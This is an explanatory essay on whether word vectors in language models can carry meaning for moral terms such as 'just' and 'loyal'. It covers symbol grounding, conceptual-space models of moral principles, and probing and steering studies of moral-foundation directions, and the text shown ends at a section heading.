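# Symbol grounding and learned concept spaces: can vectors for words like "just" and "loyal" carry meaning?

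## The symbol grounding problem and how it returns for vectors

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a system can have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people who interpret it. The problem comes from philosophy of mind and cognitive science, and it first arose for computer programs that work with discrete symbols such as words and logical formulas. Today's language models instead work with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A vector can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The point for "loyal" may lie near the point for "faithful" and far from the point for "treacherous". A person who sorted the words that way would show some grasp of what loyalty is. It is much less clear whether the machine means anything by "loyal" or has only arranged marks in a way that people find meaningful. Moral words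 are hard test cases because nobody can point at loyalty or justice the way they can point at a horse.

The dispute depends on an old distinction between syntax and semantics. Syntax concerns the form of expressions, that is, which marks there are and how they may combine. Semantics concerns what expressions mean, including what they refer to and when they are true. A program can derive "Ruth is loyal" from "All knights are loyal" and "Ruth is a knight" without using the meaning of "loyal". It only matches the shapes of the words, so it would derive "Ruth is blick" just as readily if "blick" replaced "loyal" in the first premise.

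### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens (scratches on paper, holes in a tape, events in a computer) together with explicit rules for combining them. The rules operate only on the shapes of the tokens, but it must be possible to assign meanings to the whole system systematically, so that its strings stand for objects or describe states of affairs. The definition excludes a thermostat, which behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" but contains no such rule in the form of tokens that could recombine with others.

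People can assign meanings to the tokens even if the system has none of its own. Readers supply the meaning of the words in a book, and Harnad held that people do the same for symbols in a computer, whose interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The philosopher John Searle had made a related point ten years earlier with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese questions by following rules, without knowing Chinese. Harnad wanted to know what would make the interpretation intrinsic to the system.

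Harnad illustrates the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up the characters for "zebra", finds the characters for "horse" and "stripes", then looks those up and finds more characters, in what Harnad calls a merry-go-round. The same thing happens to someone who knows no English and looks up "loyal" in an English dictionary. The entry leads to "faithful", then to "steadfast", and eventually back to "loyal".

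The task is very difficult but possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts, but they already had a first language, knowledge of the world, and some idea of what the writers were likely to write about. Harnad thought it was impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way. He added in a footnote that more text would not help, even if the learner had the whole of Chinese literature and everything else that anyone can put into symbols. The collection of text he described in 1990 resembles a language model's training data.

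Defenders of symbolic AI typically replied that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this left out the hard part, because picking out the objects and events that symbols refer to is most of what cognition has to do, and the reply leaves that work to a peripheral device. His own proposal starts from sensory experience. He saw no need for intrinsic meaning in the symbols of a machine that only has to be useful, such as an automated dictionary. But he suspected that a lack of grounding would show in practice. A program of the period might describe a scene competently yet lack the information that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room.

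### How a language model turns words into vectors

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Nobody writes rules for it about the word "loyal". Instead, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, text is first cut into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word such as "-ing", or a punctuation mark. The model then replaces each token with a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its embedding.

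The word "just" starts from the same embedding in "just a minute" and in "a just verdict". As the text passes through the layers, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens, weighted by their relevance. After a few layers, the two occurrences of "just" have different vectors, and only the one from "a just verdict" relates to justice.

The numbers come from training on next-token prediction. For each position in a text the model estimates

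P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of every possible next token given all the tokens before it. Take the sentence "She stayed loyal to her friends." After "She stayed", the model might give "home" a high probability and "loyal" a low one. Training compares this estimate with the word that actually comes next and nudges the weights so that "loyal" becomes a little more probable in that context and its rivals a little less. The procedure repeats over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words.

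"Loyal" and "faithful" occur in many of the same contexts, so a model that predicts well will tend to treat them alike, and their vectors end up close together. Linguists proposed the underlying idea, the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s. It holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears.

Closeness here usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors **u** and **v** with *n* entries each,

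cos(**u**, **v**) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

where ‖**u**‖ is the length of **u**, the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ². The value runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two dimensions, that "loyal" is (3, 4), "faithful" is (4, 3) and "treacherous" is (3, −4). Each has length 5. The cosine for "loyal" and "faithful" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and for "loyal" and "treacherous" it is (9 − 16)/25 = −0.28. Real spaces are less tidy. Opposites often share contexts (one can have a loyal friend or a treacherous one), so a model may place them closer together than a dictionary would suggest.

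This first stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then adapt the model through further training, called fine-tuning. They typically train it on chosen examples of prompts and good responses, then adjust it again using responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, and the vectors change with them.

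### Why vectors do not remove the problem

When Harnad compared neural networks with symbol systems, he listed as a strength of networks that they do not face the symbol grounding problem, as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. But the networks he had in mind learned to name objects from the sensory patterns those objects produce. A network that receives only text has no such patterns to learn from, because its inputs are the tokens whose meaning is in question.

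Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore restated the question for systems that compute with vectors. They grant that vectors differ from classical symbols. The shape of the word "loyal" is arbitrary, whereas its vector reflects the statistics of the language. But those statistics record how words go with other words, so Harnad's merry-go-round becomes what Coelho Mollo and Millière call "a carousel of numbers". *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) states that patterns of distribution can show that two words have similar meanings, but not what those meanings are. Someone given the full table of cosines for a language they have never met could learn that word 4,017 is close to word 9,230, but not that either has to do with standing by one's friends.

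Harnad later reached the same conclusion about language models as he had about symbol systems. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, he calls language models ungrounded tools, like dictionaries.

Replacing symbols with numbers, then, does not by itself supply meaning. A text-trained vector could still be about loyalty, but something else would have to account for that, perhaps the structure of the space, how the vector was trained, or the people who wrote the text.

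### The octopus

The computational linguists Bender and Koller make the best-known modern version of the sceptical case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open or a bank account. Understanding, on their definition, means recovering i from e. They argue that a system with only form to learn from gets too little information to learn M, however much form it sees.

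Bender and Koller illustrate the thesis with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks how B's attempt turned out. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say in similar-looking exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts the reply, but on their view its meaning comes entirely from A's interpretation. Finally, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that O has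 nothing useful to offer here, and that A would notice the deception if A survived.

Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without inputs, outputs or a compiler, and then asking it to run a program. They say the request is unfair because the training data never included what the model needs for the task.

The story combines two claims that have fared very differently. The first is that a learner of form alone does not learn what words mean. The second is a prediction that such a learner will fail when someone asks it a novel practical question. Searle made no such prediction about the man in the room, and allowed that his answers might be perfect. Bender and Koller held that O's answers would go wrong, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up.

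The prediction seemed right in 2019, when they typed the bear emergency into the language model GPT-2 and got back "You're not going to get away with this!", but later evidence has counted against it. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that current models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Millière and Buckner report that leading models now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person, and that they match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they are not just retrieving stored replies.

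A defender of the prediction can point out that these models have learned from more than form. Bender and Koller said from the start that their argument does not cover training with labelled relations between sentences or with records of successful interaction, and modern fine-tuning uses human judgements of this sort. They also allowed that code on GitHub includes tests pairing inputs with outputs, from which a suitably equipped learner might pick up some of the meaning of Java. Read strictly, then, the prediction may still hold for a learner trained only on form, which nobody now deploys, but it was wrong as a forecast of what language models would be able to do.

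The claim that the octopus means nothing by its words does not depend on the castaways catching it. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways never notice the switch, and the octopus still seems to mean nothing by "coconut". Bender and Koller also considered that models trained without parallel texts might one day translate as well as models trained with them, and remarked that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. That protects their thesis from evidence about performance, but the thesis then has to rest on the definition of meaning and on the premise that text alone cannot connect a learner to what speakers talk about. The premise is open to argument, since people who live in the world wrote the text.

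Models that learn only from text are now an extreme case. In a 2026 blog post that shares the paper's title, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have become more multimodal, taking in images as well as text, and more often work inside systems that use tools. Some recent robotics models learn from pictures, language, and the robot's own bodily states and movements together. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a learner gets large amounts of English text and photographs with no link between the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. A model trained on images paired with captions has the link that this learner lacks. That link probably matters a great deal for "dog" but may matter less for "loyal", because a photograph can show a dog waiting at a station but not its loyalty. The text-only case is still useful for moral words because it isolates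 how much language alone could contribute.

### Five senses of "grounding"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

*Referential grounding* is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world that it represents. It connects "Paris" to the city, and it would connect "loyal" to loyalty itself, the trait of people who stand by a friend even when doing so is against their own interests.

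*Sensorimotor grounding* links a system's representation of a word to its representations of perception and movement. For example, "football" may call up the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick, and "loyal" might call up the remembered sight of someone keeping watch at a hospital bed.

*Relational grounding* links a word to other words through inference, definition or patterns of use. For example, someone who calls Ruth loyal has to take it back if they learn that she sold her friend's secrets. "Loyal" also behaves much like "faithful" in many sentences. The cosines between vectors in an embedding space record links of this kind.

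*Communicative grounding* is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. If a manager asks for loyal staff and an employee answers "Loyal to you, or to the company?", they are working out how to use the word in their conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière place Bender and Koller's discussion of communicative intent under this kind of grounding.

*Epistemic grounding* connects language to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, looked up symptoms in a knowledge base of rules and facts about blood infections. A system could similarly look up "loyal" in an encyclopedia and retrieve an article on oaths of allegiance.

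Only the referential sense answers Harnad's question. A sensory image of the hospital bed is another representation, so we would still have to explain how it comes to be about loyalty, or even about a bed. Links between words connect them only to other words. Speakers can align their meanings only if they already have some, and the same question applies to every word in an encyclopedia article. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the one that matters for language models, but he thinks the vector grounding problem is still unsolved, while they believe they have a solution.

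### Content, reference, intentionality and understanding

The *content* of an internal state is what the state is about or represents as being the case. A state with the content that Ruth is loyal is correct if she is loyal and mistaken if she is not. This possibility of error distinguishes content from mere correlation. *Reference* is the relation between a word or state and the thing or property it picks out. Two expressions can have the same reference but differ in content. For example, "the treasurer" and "my oldest friend" may refer to the same woman, but "The treasurer is loyal" and "My oldest friend is loyal" give different information.

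Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean the property of being about something, which has no special connection with intending to act. Intentionality is *derived* when it comes from interpreters, as with a map or a camera image, and *original* when a system has it on its own. Harnad's "intrinsic" meaning is the same thing as original intentionality.

*Understanding* is an ability of a whole agent or system, roughly the ability to grasp what is meant and to use it in thinking and acting. Bender and Koller define it more narrowly, as recovering a speaker's intent. A letter that praises a friend's loyalty has content without understanding anything, but its content depends on its readers. Something may lack understanding even when its content doesn't depend on readers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models are about the world in their own right, but they say explicitly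 that this does not entail a mind, an understanding of language, or consciousness. A model's vector for "loyal" could therefore refer to loyalty without the model understanding what being loyal requires of anyone.

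## Concepts as regions in a space, and the moral maps built from them

An embedding space is one kind of concept space, a mathematical space in which concepts are points, directions or regions and distance stands for dissimilarity. Another kind, which Gärdenfors (2004) calls a conceptual space in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, starts from qualities that people can name. He places it between symbols, which he finds too coarse for many purposes, and neural networks, which he finds too fine-grained.

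A conceptual space consists of quality dimensions D₁, …, Dₙ. Each dimension is a way things can be alike or different, such as temperature, weight or pitch. Each also has its own shape; weight, for example, is a half-line that begins at zero. An object is a point ⟨d₁, …, dₙ⟩ with one value on each dimension, and the closer two points are, the more alike the objects are. Colour has three dimensions (hue, intensity and lightness), and orange is closer to yellow than to blue.

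A concept is a region of the space. Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts, which include most concepts expressed by simple words, are *convex* regions. A region is convex if, for any two points **v** and **w** inside it, every point between them is also inside it. In ordinary geometry, the points between **v** and **w** are t**v** + (1 − t)**w**, with t from 0 to 1. So if two shades both count as red, any shade between them should too. Gärdenfors treats convexity as a necessary condition for a natural concept and allows that it may not be sufficient.

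Vowels fit the proposal well. In 1961 Fairbanks and Grubb plotted American vowels by two of the frequencies present in the sound, and the examples of each vowel filled a convex region. People could tell vowels apart long before phoneticians discovered which two frequencies to measure.

The theory also fits the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. A robin, for example, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. The most typical member, called the *prototype*, can sit at the centre of a convex region. One can also start with a prototype for each concept and assign every point in the space to the nearest prototype, which divides the space into a *Voronoi tessellation*.

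With straight-line distance, the regions of a Voronoi tessellation are always convex. A point **x** is nearer to prototype **p** than to prototype **q** when ‖**x** − **p**‖² < ‖**x** − **q**‖². Multiplying out and cancelling ‖**x**‖² from both sides leaves

2**x** · (**q** − **p**) < ‖**q**‖² − ‖**p**‖².

No squares of **x** remain, so the boundary between two prototypes is a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions. Each prototype's region contains the points on its side of all these boundaries, so the region is convex, meaning it has no dents.

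### "Just" and "loyal" on two axes

Take a space with two invented axes, each running from 0 to 10. The horizontal axis, x, measures impartiality, and the vertical axis, y, measures standing by one's own. Put the prototype of "just" at (9, 2) and the prototype of "loyal" at (2, 9). Now suppose a clerk finds out that a friend has committed fraud and reports it, and that this act scores 8 for impartiality and 3 for standing by one's own. Its distances from the prototypes are

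to "just": √((8 − 9)² + (3 − 2)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

to "loyal": √((8 − 2)² + (3 − 9)²) = √72 ≈ 8.49

so the act falls well inside the region for "just". The boundary consists of the points that are equally far from both prototypes. Setting the two squared distances equal leaves y = x, which means that any act scoring higher on impartiality than on standing by one's own counts as just.

The rule works less well away from the prototypes. Someone who scores 9 on both axes is exactly 7 from each prototype, so the rule classifies an exceptionally just and loyal person as a borderline case. Someone who scores 0 on both is also on the boundary, despite being neither just nor loyal. Assigning each point to its nearest prototype suits virtues less well than colours, because one person can have several virtues, while a shade of red is not also a shade of blue.

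The result also depends on how heavily each axis is weighted, and arithmetic alone can't determine the right weighting. Suppose a judge hands her brother's trial to a colleague and then sits with the family in court. If this act is at (7, 6), it is 4.47 from "just" and 5.83 from "loyal", so it is classified as just. If differences along the axis for standing by one's own count double, the distances become 8.25 and 7.81, and the act is classified as loyal.

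The arithmetic doesn't use the names of the axes either. If x were sweetness and y saltiness, we could use the same numbers to classify snacks. The map is about justice and loyalty because a person named the axes, placed the prototypes and scored the acts.

Gärdenfors traces sensory dimensions such as pitch and temperature to perceptual mechanisms that are partly inborn. People learn other dimensions later (small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass), and some come from culture or science, as when Newton separated mass from weight. Gärdenfors says that the dimensions of social roles must have some geometrical structure, but that we know little about it. He considers ignorance of the relevant dimensions the main obstacle to applying his theory, since researchers have worked out the geometry almost only for perception. The two moral axes here and the numbers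 on them are guesses.

Nobody has to choose what each dimension of an embedding measures, but the dimensions have no names, and few people could say what the 300th number in the vector for "loyal" tracks. The distances between words do not single out any axes either. If someone rotates the two-axis map by 45 degrees, every distance stays the same, but one axis now measures how far impartiality exceeds standing by one's own, and the other measures their total. Researchers can search an embedding space for a probe direction, one that best separates texts about loyalty, say, from other texts, but they need texts that someone has already labelled.

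### Networks that learn moral categories

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that people acquire moral concepts much as neural networks acquire categories. The activity levels of the units in a layer form a vector, which is a point in a space. *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (Churchland, 1998) describes a network trained on photographs. Training had divided the space of its middle layer into faces and non-faces, and the faces into male and female, with a "hot spot" for each person the network had learned to recognise. Churchland suggests that some layer of the brain contains a similar moral space. It would separate morally significant acts from insignificant ones, then bad acts from praiseworthy ones, and would contain prototypes for acts such as lying, cheating, betraying and stealing.

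On this account, someone who sees the clerk's report as a betrayal has a pattern of brain activity close to the prototype for betraying. A situation is morally ambiguous if it tends to activate two prototypes that call for incompatible responses. Moral argument is then largely an attempt to move another person's brain activity towards a different prototype. One of the clerk's colleagues might dwell on the long friendship, and another on the people who lost their savings. Churchland's own example is abortion, where one side compares the fetus to "a mindless clutch of cells" and the other to "a miniature person". Two people with the same moral training can disagree because they bring different information and concerns to the same facts.

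The face network was real, but Churchland labelled his drawing of the moral space "conjectural". His account also relies on standards from outside the network. These artificial networks learn from a "teacher" program that measures their errors, and someone has to decide what counts as an error. Churchland describes moral failure in people as the lack of a "suitable" hierarchy of prototypes, and he acknowledges that words like "suitable" get their sense partly from the moral understanding in common sense and the law. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the idea that a state's position in such a space could determine what the state is about. In *Making Moral Space*, Andy Clark accepted the state spaces but disagreed with Churchland about the role of moral talk and exchange.

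Marcello Guarini built a small moral space of this kind and analysed it in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013). His Moral Case Classifier takes in a short description one phrase at a time, for example that Jill kills Jack in self-defence. The descriptions are limited to two people, two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences, each with its own input vector. The network has 24 hidden units and keeps a copy of their previous values so that earlier phrases can affect how it processes later ones. Guarini trained its single output on 59 cases, towards 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones, and tested it on another 267.

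Each case becomes a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini gave the network no data on which cases were alike, so he says the similarity space comes "for free" from learning to sort the permissible from the impermissible. To interpret the 24 unnamed dimensions, he used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. Permissible and impermissible cases separated along the first of these directions. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards one end, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the other.

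The network did not always classify cases that lay close together in this space the same way. Guarini included cases modelled on philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment in which someone wakes up connected to a sick violinist who will die if disconnected. He trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing someone for the same reason as impermissible. Yet the point for one of the killing cases lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

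That result depends on a particular measure, called Mahalanobis distance. For a point **x** and a cluster with mean **μ** and covariance matrix S, which records how the cluster spreads, it is

√((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ S⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)).

Guarini's measure gives less weight to a gap in a direction where the cluster is already spread out. He chose it provisionally. He knew of no research on which measure people use when they compare moral cases, and he accepted that a different one might change which cases count as similar. The same problem arose with the judge and her brother, but here the space has 24 dimensions.

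The similarity space depends partly on Guarini's choices, because he supplied the verdicts that trained the network and chose which motives and consequences its inputs would include. The network's vector for "kills" is an arbitrary code, so the network would behave the same if that code stood for "paints".

Howard and Muntean, in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), propose an agent that learns from records of human behaviour instead of following moral rules, an idea they say Guarini and others had already suggested. In their earlier paper, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016), the agent receives data on how people typically behave, some background knowledge and a set of dispositional traits, and classifies an action as morally right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation, it should predict behaviour consistent with the data it learned from.

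Evolutionary computation shapes the neural network that links the inputs to the output. It typically starts with many candidate networks, scores each one on the task, discards the worst, and makes new candidates by altering and combining the best. Howard and Muntean also consider extending the approach to a method called NEAT, which evolves the pattern of connections as well as their strengths.

Their example comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's image of a lifeboat with room for only some of the people in the water. In a simple version, each record might list the free seats, the swimmers and the people those on board rescued. If most people in the records rescued a brother before a stranger, networks that class this as right would score well and survive, and the agent would come to favour loyalty. If people drew lots instead, the surviving networks would be closer to "just". Evolution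 can find the pattern without a programmer writing it down, but people still supply the behaviour and decide that matching it counts as success.

### Moral principles as regions

Martin Peterson applied Gärdenfors's geometry to ethics more directly in his book *The Ethics of Technology* (2017). Each point in his space is a situation that calls for a moral choice, and each region is a moral principle. He begins with paradigm cases, in which there is little or no doubt about what to do and why, and finds the principle that best explains each one. People then judge how morally similar all the cases are. He draws Voronoi regions around the paradigm cases, so that a new case falls under the principle of the paradigm it most resembles. His five principles are cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. The fairness principle, which rules out technologies that lead to unfair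 inequalities among the people they affect, comes closest to "just", but none of the five resembles "loyal".

Reviewers of the book objected that "similar from a moral point of view" might not have a single meaning. Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that one person might compare two cases by their risk of catastrophe and another by their fairness. Peterson would then have "a common moral-similarity label, but no common concept", and little reason to average people's answers. Lokhorst (2018), in the review *Martin Peterson*, asked "most similar with respect to what?" and listed more than a hundred virtues that could serve as the standard, including impartiality, justice and loyalty.

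Verheyen and Peterson (2020) responded with new data in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, surveying 475 students in a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University. Each student read ten cases, two for each principle, and rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale. Students were told to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical likenesses, but not which moral features to compare. They also chose which principle, if any, should apply to each case.

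Of the students who completed the survey, 219 answered questions about the principles before making the comparisons, and 256 made the comparisons first. After Verheyen and Peterson excluded students who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or said that they had not tried hard enough, 173 remained in the first group and 219 in the second.

To turn the ratings into a map, the researchers used multidimensional scaling. They averaged the ratings for each pair of cases and subtracted the average from 8, so that similar pairs got low numbers. A computer program then arranged ten points so that the distance dᵢⱼ between cases i and j came as close as possible to the corresponding number after a linear rescaling, δᵢⱼ. The remaining mismatch is called stress:

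stress = √( Σ(δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ² ).

In three dimensions, the stress was 0.088 in both versions of the survey, just below the cut-off of 0.092 for a map worth interpreting. Random numbers gave 0.140 on average. The maps passed by a wider margin when the researchers compared them with maps made from shuffled copies of the students' own ratings.

The two cases for each principle lay close together in three dimensions, even when students rated similarity before seeing the principles. One pair was internet censorship in China and a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from banning fracking. In two dimensions, however, the cases about autonomy and fairness overlapped. For every case, students chose the principle the researchers had intended more often than any other, with between 46% and 86% choosing it.

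### Do people share one moral space?

Verheyen and Peterson report a reliability of 0.99 for the average ratings. This sounds like near-total agreement, but the ratings of any two students correlated at only 0.29 on average in the first version and 0.23 in the second. An average over many people can be very stable even if they agree only weakly. If ratings correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k people is

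kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which comes to 0.99 for r = 0.29 and k = 173. A class divided between students who compared cases by danger and students who compared them by fairness could give an equally stable average. The 0.99 therefore does not answer Shrader-Frechette.

The individual-differences analysis is a better reply. It starts from one map for the whole group and estimates how much weight each student puts on each dimension, which stretches or squeezes the map to fit that student's ratings. Students who ignored a dimension, or judged by a standard unrelated to the group's, should have weights near zero, but the smallest weight on any dimension was 0.76. The students seem to have used the same dimensions but weighted them differently.

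Even so, the differences were large. Only 9% of students matched all ten cases with the intended principles, and those who matched fewer tended to fit the group's map less well. The structure that students shared was also mostly in which cases they placed close together. When the researchers kept only one case per principle, they could not distinguish most of the resulting maps from maps of shuffled ratings. The experiment gives good evidence that students saw the paired cases as alike, but much weaker evidence that the distances between different principles mean anything.

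Verheyen and Peterson see an advantage in having several prototypes for each principle, because one can then draw a separate tessellation for each choice of prototypes and count how often a case falls under each principle. An act near the line between "just" and "loyal" could then be mostly just and partly loyal, rather than wholly one or the other. They admit that this does not capture how someone weighs conflicting duties, because the similarity ratings record only the result of that weighing.

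Lokhorst also asked why there should be five principles. Any set of points divides a space into Voronoi regions, so four or six would have worked as well, and he suspected that Peterson had listed topics fashionable in engineering ethics. The students in the experiment chose "none of the principles" only 3% to 4% of the time, but the researchers had selected the cases to fit the five principles. The wording may also have helped students match cases to principles. The question in the Denton case was whether it was right to restrict the "independence, self-governance and freedom" of property owners, and the definition of the autonomy principle uses the same terms.

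Verheyen and Peterson say that using their map as a guide to new cases requires assuming that people's similarity judgments are reasonably accurate. They do not claim that the map shows what is right. The judgments also connect the map to its subject. The students understood what censorship and unfairness were before they rated anything, but the scaling program received only 45 average ratings from each version of the survey, and it would have produced the same map if those numbers had come from comparisons of ten unrelated things.

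## What has been measured about fairness and loyalty inside language models

A language model starts with random weights and has to learn about fairness from text, unlike the students in Verheyen and Peterson's survey. Researchers can search a trained model for directions that correspond to fairness or loyalty and test them against human labels. In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported that language models arrange actions in embedding space in a way that matches people's sense of right and wrong. They were looking for one general moral direction, but in newer studies researchers look for a separate direction for each kind of moral concern.

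Most of these studies take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed. In this theory, moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, or "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty, and a recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve). Fairness is the foundation closest to "just". Each foundation also covers its violations, so "loyalty" includes betrayal. The psychologists expected the foundations to form two families, with care and fairness protecting individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity holding groups together.

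### How to find a direction for loyalty

Researchers start with two sets of short texts, one about loyalty and one for contrast. They run each text through the model and record its activation at some layer, which is the vector the model has computed by that point, often the one for the last token. They average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other:

**v** = (**m**_loyal − **m**_contrast) / ‖**m**_loyal − **m**_contrast‖.

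Dividing the difference between the two averages by its length gives a direction, **v**, of length 1. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the loyalty texts average (4, 5) while the contrast texts average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so **v** is (0.6, 0.8).

Researchers score a new text by projecting its activation **h** onto the loyalty direction **v**, which means computing **v** · **h**. If **v** is (0.6, 0.8), a text at (2, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 and a text at (3, 0) scores 1.8, so the first lies further towards loyalty.

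Steering uses the same direction to change what the model does. While the model processes a text, the researchers replace **h** with **h** + α**v**, where α sets the size of the change. With α = 5, the text at (2, 3) moves to (5, 7) and its score rises from 3.6 to 8.6. If the model's answers then change in the expected way, the direction influences those answers as well as recording a difference between texts.

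A linear probe is another way to find a direction. It estimates the probability that a text is about loyalty as 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + b)), and training adjusts the vector **w** and the number b until the estimates fit the labels. The probe direction is **w** rescaled to length 1.

### From vignettes to Reddit posts

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used differences of averages in seven pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each pair had a pretrained base model and a version that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

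The texts were one-sentence scenes, or vignettes, from a set that psychologists use with people. One scene for care shows a teenage boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway. A language model wrote more scenes in the same style, and human experts reviewed them, until each foundation had more than 200. The contrast scenes showed people breaking social conventions without doing anything immoral.

Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. For each foundation, they measured the gap between the scores of its posts and those of non-moral posts, in units of the typical spread within each group. In the seven base models, every foundation's posts separated from the non-moral posts, by between 0.16 and 0.71 units. The median gap was largest for authority, at 0.39, and smallest for loyalty, at 0.24.

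A separation of 0.24 is small. In the median base model, a randomly chosen loyalty post had about a 56% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen non-moral post, where guessing would give 50%. Even that is a best case, because it comes from the layer with the largest separation in the right direction. In the base version of the smaller Llama model, the separation for loyalty stayed near zero through the late layers. In three of the four Llama models, fairness posts scored below non-moral posts at some layers.

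Base models already have these directions, so fine-tuning cannot be their source, but it does change them. The effect varies between model families. Fine-tuning increased the separation for care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model, but reduced the separation for all five foundations by 0.09 to 0.34 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, also found weaker structure after fine-tuning. They extracted a direction for each of 20 values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which places compatible values side by side on a circle and conflicting ones opposite each other. When they computed the directions as differences of averages, the similarities between directions correlated with the theory at 0.46 in a base Qwen model and 0.24 in its fine-tuned version. They present this as an effect of fine-tuning in general, but Yu and colleagues'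 results suggest that a Llama model might have behaved differently.

### Steering answers about loyalty

For the steering test, Yu and colleagues gave the models a moral questionnaire designed for people, which asks for ratings from 1 to 5. They calculated each model's average rating from the probabilities it gave to the five answers. They varied the push in both directions, up to a fifth of the typical length of an activation. At the layer they selected for the strongest response, the rating for the foundation rose almost linearly with the push in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Pushes of this size lowered scores on a broad test of academic knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

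The effect on loyalty was again among the weaker ones. In the fine-tuned version of the smaller Llama model, one unit of push raised the fairness rating by about 0.19 points and the loyalty rating by only 0.08.

Yu and colleagues also tried to break the directions into smaller parts using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few of tens of thousands of learned features. For each foundation, they picked the ten features most closely aligned with its direction. They then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most strongly, had a language model describe what the passages had in common, and asked human experts to check the descriptions.

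Some features near the care direction responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. The features that the checkers accepted under fairness included one for laws and court decisions, one for business ethics and, oddly, one for the strength of evidence in studies. No feature could be confidently labelled as loyalty from its best examples. Yu and colleagues blame the small sample of documents, and they may be right, because pushing along the ten loyalty features together still changed the tested models' answers about loyalty.

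### One moral detector or several

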